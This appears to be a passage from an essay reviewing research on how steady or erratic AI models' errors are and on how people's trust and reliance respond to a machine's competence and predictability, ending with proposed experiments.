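On fixed sets of tasks, errors have clearly become rarer, and a success has become better evidence of further success. The share of errors that are erratic appears to have stayed the same or risen, except on easy questions, but this evidence comes from small samples and mostly from old models. To test this properly, researchers would need to run successive models from the same developer on the same tasks, with about 30 runs of each task and several hand-checked wordings. They would also need to report steady and erratic error separately, because the erratic share can rise even while both kinds of error are falling.

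The number of tasks matters as much as the number of runs. Suppose two runs of one model differ on 13 per cent of tasks, and two runs of its successor differ on 10 per cent. Researchers would need to run roughly 1,800 tasks twice with each model to have a good chance of detecting that difference, if each model had a separate set of tasks. They would need fewer if both models ran the same tasks, but 26 would still be far too few.

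To test whether failures become easier to foresee, researchers would have to repeat forecasting tests like those of Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues with each new model, and include enough hard tasks that the best models still fail often. They would then count the failures among the tasks that the forecaster recommends giving to the model. That count can fall because the model fails less or because the forecasts improve, so they would also have to report how many failures to expect if they had chosen the same number of tasks at random.

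## Do people respond to competence, to predictability or to both?

Hardly anyone runs a model 30 times on the same task before relying on it. Most people go by the answers they see, and experiments can show which features of those answers sway them. The results describe what people do, which may not be what the evidence about a system justifies. If people relied on a machine that was consistent but usually wrong, they would be responding to its predictability, but their reliance would be unwarranted.

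To find out which quality people respond to, a researcher has to change one and keep the other fixed. This is difficult because a change that makes a machine more erratic usually also makes it wrong more often.

### Steady and erratic pumps

Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, asked people to run a simulated milk pasteurisation plant. A pump sent raw milk to a heater. Milk that left the heater at 70 to 85 degrees counted as pasteurised, cooler milk went back through the heater, and hotter milk burned and went to waste. Operators controlled the heating themselves but could leave the pump to an automatic controller.

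The pump could have a constant error, where it always missed the requested flow by the same proportion, or a variable error, where its flow scattered at random around the requested rate. These are examples of bias and variance respectively. The flow display could have either kind of error too. An operator who notices that a pump always delivers 10 per cent too much can ask for less, but she can't correct a variable error in advance.

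Trust fell at any sign of incompetence, even one that had no effect on the plant's overall performance. Experience mostly changed trust very little, but Lee, who later repeated the experiment, describes an exception in the original study. Operators tended to trust the pump more over time if it worked exactly or had a constant error, but not if its error varied. They seem to have tolerated the constant error because they could learn it.

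This is compatible with Muir and Moray's conclusion that trust rested mainly on perceived competence, because their idea of competence included some stability. In Lee's version of the questionnaire, which follows theirs, operators rate the pump's competence by how far it performs its function properly and produces the requested flow. An erratic pump often fails to produce the requested flow, so an operator who disliked its instability could rate it low on competence.

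Lee tested 12 male students in Japan and analysed the results of nine, because the other three let the plant crash. In this version, the constant error made the pump deliver 10 per cent more than the operator requested, and the variable error had a standard deviation of 2 per cent. Averaging over the three kinds of display gives these results:

| Pump | Trust (0 to 100) | Milk successfully pasteurised |
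|---|---|---|
| Exact | 80 | 95% |
| Constant error | 76 | 91% |
| Variable error | 80 | 95% |

The differences in trust followed the plant's output rather than the pump's stability, but they were too small to be statistically significant. Trust in the erratic pump also rose over the four runs, unlike in the original experiment. These findings are not enough to show that the operators cared only about results.

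But the constant error was much larger than the variable one. Their average squared errors were 10² = 100 and 2² = 4, a ratio of 25 to 1. At the usual flow of 20 litres a second, the constant error added 2 litres, while the variable error typically added or removed about 0.4. Nine of the 12 participants knew that there were errors but couldn't say how the errors differed. Because Lee's experiment compared a large steady error with a small erratic one, it can't show which people would mind more if both did the same harm.

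The display had a clearer effect. Operators' trust averaged 83 when the display was accurate, 79 when it was wrong by a constant proportion and 75 when it was erratic. The difference between the accurate and erratic displays was statistically significant, though nine people are too few for a firm conclusion. The display may have had a clearer effect because operators looked at it directly but had to infer small fluctuations in the flow.

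Lee also found that ratings of dependability predicted trust best at every stage, whereas Muir and Moray had found that faith was the best predictor at first and predictability only at the end. Lee's finding doesn't help much in separating competence from predictability, because operators rated dependability by saying how far they could count on the pump to do its job, which is almost the same as saying whether they trusted it.

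### Errors that people can learn

A fairer comparison needs machines that perform equally well but fail in different ways. In *Impact of agents' errors on performance, reliance and trust in human-agent collaboration*, Daronnat, Azzopardi and Halvey had people work with automated agents that performed similarly but made different kinds of errors. Some agents set the wrong priorities, others left things out, and others acted less accurately. If people trust such agents differently, the difference probably comes from the kind of error rather than the agents' performance.

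Predictability seems to matter. *Inferring Trust From Users' Behaviours* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2021) reports that agents' predictability had a positive effect on people's trust, task performance and cognitive load (the mental effort the task demands). The effect on performance is the most relevant to warranted reliance. If people perform better with a predictable agent, they are probably making good use of being able to anticipate it, whereas they might trust it more simply because it is comfortable to work with.

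These participants worked with the agents in real time, whereas *Impact of Agent Reliability and Predictability on Trust* (Daronnat, Azzopardi and colleagues) describes most earlier research as turn-based. Someone who has to react within seconds has no time to check what an agent does, so she depends heavily on predicting it. An engineer reading an assistant's answer has more time to check it and may care less about predictability.

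Errors are easiest to anticipate when they follow a simple pattern that repeats. Suppose the engineer gives her assistant 20 truss problems, four of which involve large trusses with more than six supports, and it fails exactly those four. The chance that four random failures would all fall on the large trusses is only 1 in 4,845, so she can be confident about when to overrule the assistant. If it solves half of the large trusses, she might see only two failures, both on large ones. The chance of that happening at random is about 3 per cent, so she should suspect a pattern but collect more evidence. If it fails one problem in five at random, there is no pattern to learn, though she may still think she sees one.

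People don't always judge a machine more favorably when its failures are foreseeable. In a driving simulator, Lee compared two kinds of failure in a partly automated car. Some came from a known limitation, as when a system detects lane markings poorly in bad weather, and others were unforeseeable malfunctions. Lee concludes that users probably respond more to whether a failure occurs in a risky situation than to the kind of failure. This fits less well with the findings of Daronnat and colleagues. Perhaps people need more than a few drives to learn to use a known limitation, or perhaps the danger mattered more to them than its cause.

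### What people notice in a chatbot's answers

Experiments with language models have mostly varied how competent or convincing a model seems. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model Interactions*, Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) instructed a chatbot built on Google's Gemini 2.0 to show low, medium or high levels of warmth and competence. Fifty-eight people, mostly young adults, talked to all nine versions about a topic such as biology or relationships and rated their trust on a seven-point scale. Raising competence from low to high increased trust by 2.3 points, while the same change in warmth increased it by 0.6. Only 0.3 of the 2.3 points came from the step from medium to high competence.

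So people responded strongly to apparent competence. But Kadambi and colleagues define competence as capability and coherence together, so the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from each. People also rated each combination after only two exchanges, too few to learn whether it was stable. And a trust rating doesn't show whether someone would have acted on a wrong answer.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) also measured reliance in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer factual and mathematical questions. These people treated contradictions as a warning sign, and one trusted ChatGPT less because it did not answer simple questions consistently.

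The team then ran an experiment in which 308 people answered difficult questions with help from a fictional model called Theta. The researchers had prepared Theta's responses with ChatGPT and Perplexity, a search tool built on language models. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it came with links to sources. This gave eight combinations, and each person saw more than one.

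Explanations made people more likely to rely on Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, because they increased reliance on right answers, though less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones.

Some of the explanations contradicted themselves. People relied less on a wrong answer when its explanation was contradictory than when the explanation was consistent or absent. The evidence for this is weaker than the sample of 308 suggests. The contradictions arose naturally in three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers, and those three answers may have been less plausible in other ways too.

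Users can also detect a contradiction within one answer more easily than instability between answers, because they don't have to ask twice. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2026) summarise the earlier experiment as showing that people are largely sensitive to the consistency of responses but less so to their correctness. This is understandable, because someone who doesn't know whether collecting rainwater is legal in Colorado can still notice that an answer first calls it legal and then illegal.

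People's beliefs about language models may affect how they use such clues. Chen and colleagues made short videos that presented the models as machines, tools or companions. In a study of 604 people, the machine video, which explained how the models generate text, made people less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. Someone who thinks of a chatbot as a companion might excuse a contradiction as a slip of the tongue, but the study doesn't establish this as the reason.

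People also respond to how an answer is worded. *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou, 2025) describes earlier experiments in which people relied on plainly stated answers even more than on answers that claimed to be certain. Hedges such as "I think" made people more careful, but models rarely expressed a level of confidence unless prompted. When Rathi and colleagues prompted GPT-4o to do so, about 15 per cent of its most strongly worded answers were wrong, averaged over five languages. So people rely most on a chatbot's normal style, a plain statement with no hedge to warn them that it might be wrong.

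### What a single answer hides

An operator in Lee's plant watched the pump through 80 steps in each run, so she had many chances to see an erratic reading. Someone who asks a chatbot a question usually sees one answer. Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) argue in *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust* that showing only one answer hides the others the model might have given, and may lead users to think the model is more certain than it is. A user who can judge the answer learns something about the model's competence but nothing about its stability.

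The engineer could tell the steady model A from the erratic model B only by repeating a question, so asking more questions doesn't help if they are all different. Suppose two runs of her assistant differ on 13 per cent of tasks, as GPT-5.5's did on τ-bench, and she repeats one question in 20. On average she will need about eight repeats to see a difference, and by then she will have asked about 150 different questions.

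Convincing answers make a user less likely to check them. Muir and Moray found that the more operators trusted the automation, the less they monitored it. Kim and colleagues found that people who saw an explanation, sources or both were more confident in their own answers and less likely to ask a follow-up question. A good explanation can therefore stop a user from asking the question that would have revealed a different answer.

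The user also has to judge from one answer how well the model will do other tasks. In Muir and Moray's experiments, distrust in one function of a component spread to another function of the same component, but not to independent components or other systems. If people treat a chatbot as one component, a mistake about history may lower their trust in its arithmetic. An impressive answer may also raise their trust in everything else the chatbot does, although those experiments don't show that trust spreads as distrust does. Such inferences can be badly wrong. The small DeepSeek model that did so well on school mathematics failed most of the olympiad problems.

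Swoopes and colleagues tested whether seeing how a model's answers vary changes what people think of it. They showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, GPT-4's answers to a question in three ways: a single answer, ten answers at once, and ten answers with similar passages highlighted in the same colour. They found no statistically significant difference in how much people trusted the model.

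This doesn't show that revealing variation has no effect. With 19 people who each see both versions, a study is likely to detect only differences of about two-thirds of a standard deviation or more. The researchers also analysed the four questions separately, which left about five people per question.

In the interviews, several people checked the ten answers against each other and took agreement as a sign that the model was reliable. One said that disagreement among the answers to an unusual question would lower their trust. But the same person saw ten differing answers about who invented the light bulb and took the variety as a sign that the model was knowledgeable.

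That reading can be reasonable. Several inventors contributed to the light bulb, so ten different answers to who invented it may each add something true. The same reading would be a mistake for a question with only one right answer. Users who see a list of ten answers therefore have to work out for themselves whether the answers add to one another or conflict.

Another question in the study was a logic puzzle with one right answer. Clarissa, Olive and Keira come from different families. Clarissa and Olive are each the youngest child, and Keira is the eldest. Olive has a sister, and the other two have brothers. The puzzle is to work out which of them has an elder brother. The answer is Clarissa, but in one set of ten answers, eight began by naming Keira. The single answer that people saw also named Keira. Someone who saw all ten could tell that the model was unsure, but she would have been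 wrong if she had gone with the majority. Her best clue was that a few answers began with Keira and then argued for Clarissa.

### Better reliance or merely less

Showing variation could help people reject wrong answers, or just make them warier of every answer. Suppose 80 of an assistant's 100 answers are right, and its user currently accepts 90 per cent of the right answers and 90 per cent of the wrong ones. The table compares her current behaviour with two ways it might change.

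| What the user accepts | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of all answers | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| 70% of all answers | 56 | 14 | 80% |
| 85% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones | 68 | 6 | 92% |

In the second row she relies on the assistant less but is no better at choosing which answers to accept. Whether this helps her depends on how much harm a mistake does. If she gains 1 for a right answer and loses 1 for a wrong one, her total falls from 54 to 42. If she loses 10 for a wrong answer, her overall loss shrinks from 108 to 84, but she would do better still to stop using the assistant. In the third row her total is 62 with the smaller penalty and 8 with the larger one, so she gains in both cases.

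Which row is realistic depends partly on the model. Disagreement between answers can reveal errors that vary from one answer to the next, but not errors the model repeats. If the model keeps giving the same wrong answer to a question, seeing it ten times could make her more confident in it than seeing it once.

The effect of extra information also depends on what people do with it. Sources improved people's choices in the experiment by Kim and colleagues, so extra information doesn't have to raise or lower trust uniformly. But in some studies of automated cars that Lee reviews, drivers who learned about a system's limitations in advance trusted it less at first. A trust rating alone doesn't show whether that lower trust was appropriate or led drivers to switch the system off on roads where it worked well.

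To find out, researchers could first run a model many times on each question, then divide participants into three groups. One group would see a single answer to each question, another would see five, and the third would see a single answer with a general warning that the model is sometimes inconsistent. Participants would earn money for accepting right answers, lose money for accepting wrong ones, and have the option of paying a small fee to check an answer. If the group with five answers accepted fewer wrong answers than the group with the warning, and just as many right ones, the variation itself would have helped participants decide which answers to accept. If both groups became equally cautious about everything, the five answers would have worked only as a warning.

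The questions would have to include some that the model consistently gets wrong, since those are where the display could do harm. The groups would also have to be much larger than 19. Researchers would need roughly 390 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a fall from 50 to 40 per cent in how often people accept wrong answers, if each person judged one wrong answer. They would need fewer people if each judged several.

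A second experiment could separate competence from predictability. Every participant would work with an assistant that solves 80 per cent of truss problems. In one group the assistant would always fail on large trusses, in another it would always fail on a fixed set of problems with nothing in common, and in the third it would fail at random. If people responded only to competence, all three groups would rely on their assistants to the same extent. If they made good use of predictability, the first group would learn not to give the assistant large trusses, and would earn more than the other two. The researchers could also compare each person's choices with the best choices available to someone who had seen the same answers, to measure how far actual reliance departs from warranted reliance.

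Both experiments should last for weeks, because habits take time to form. Someone may read five answers to every question in a laboratory but soon stop after the first at work.
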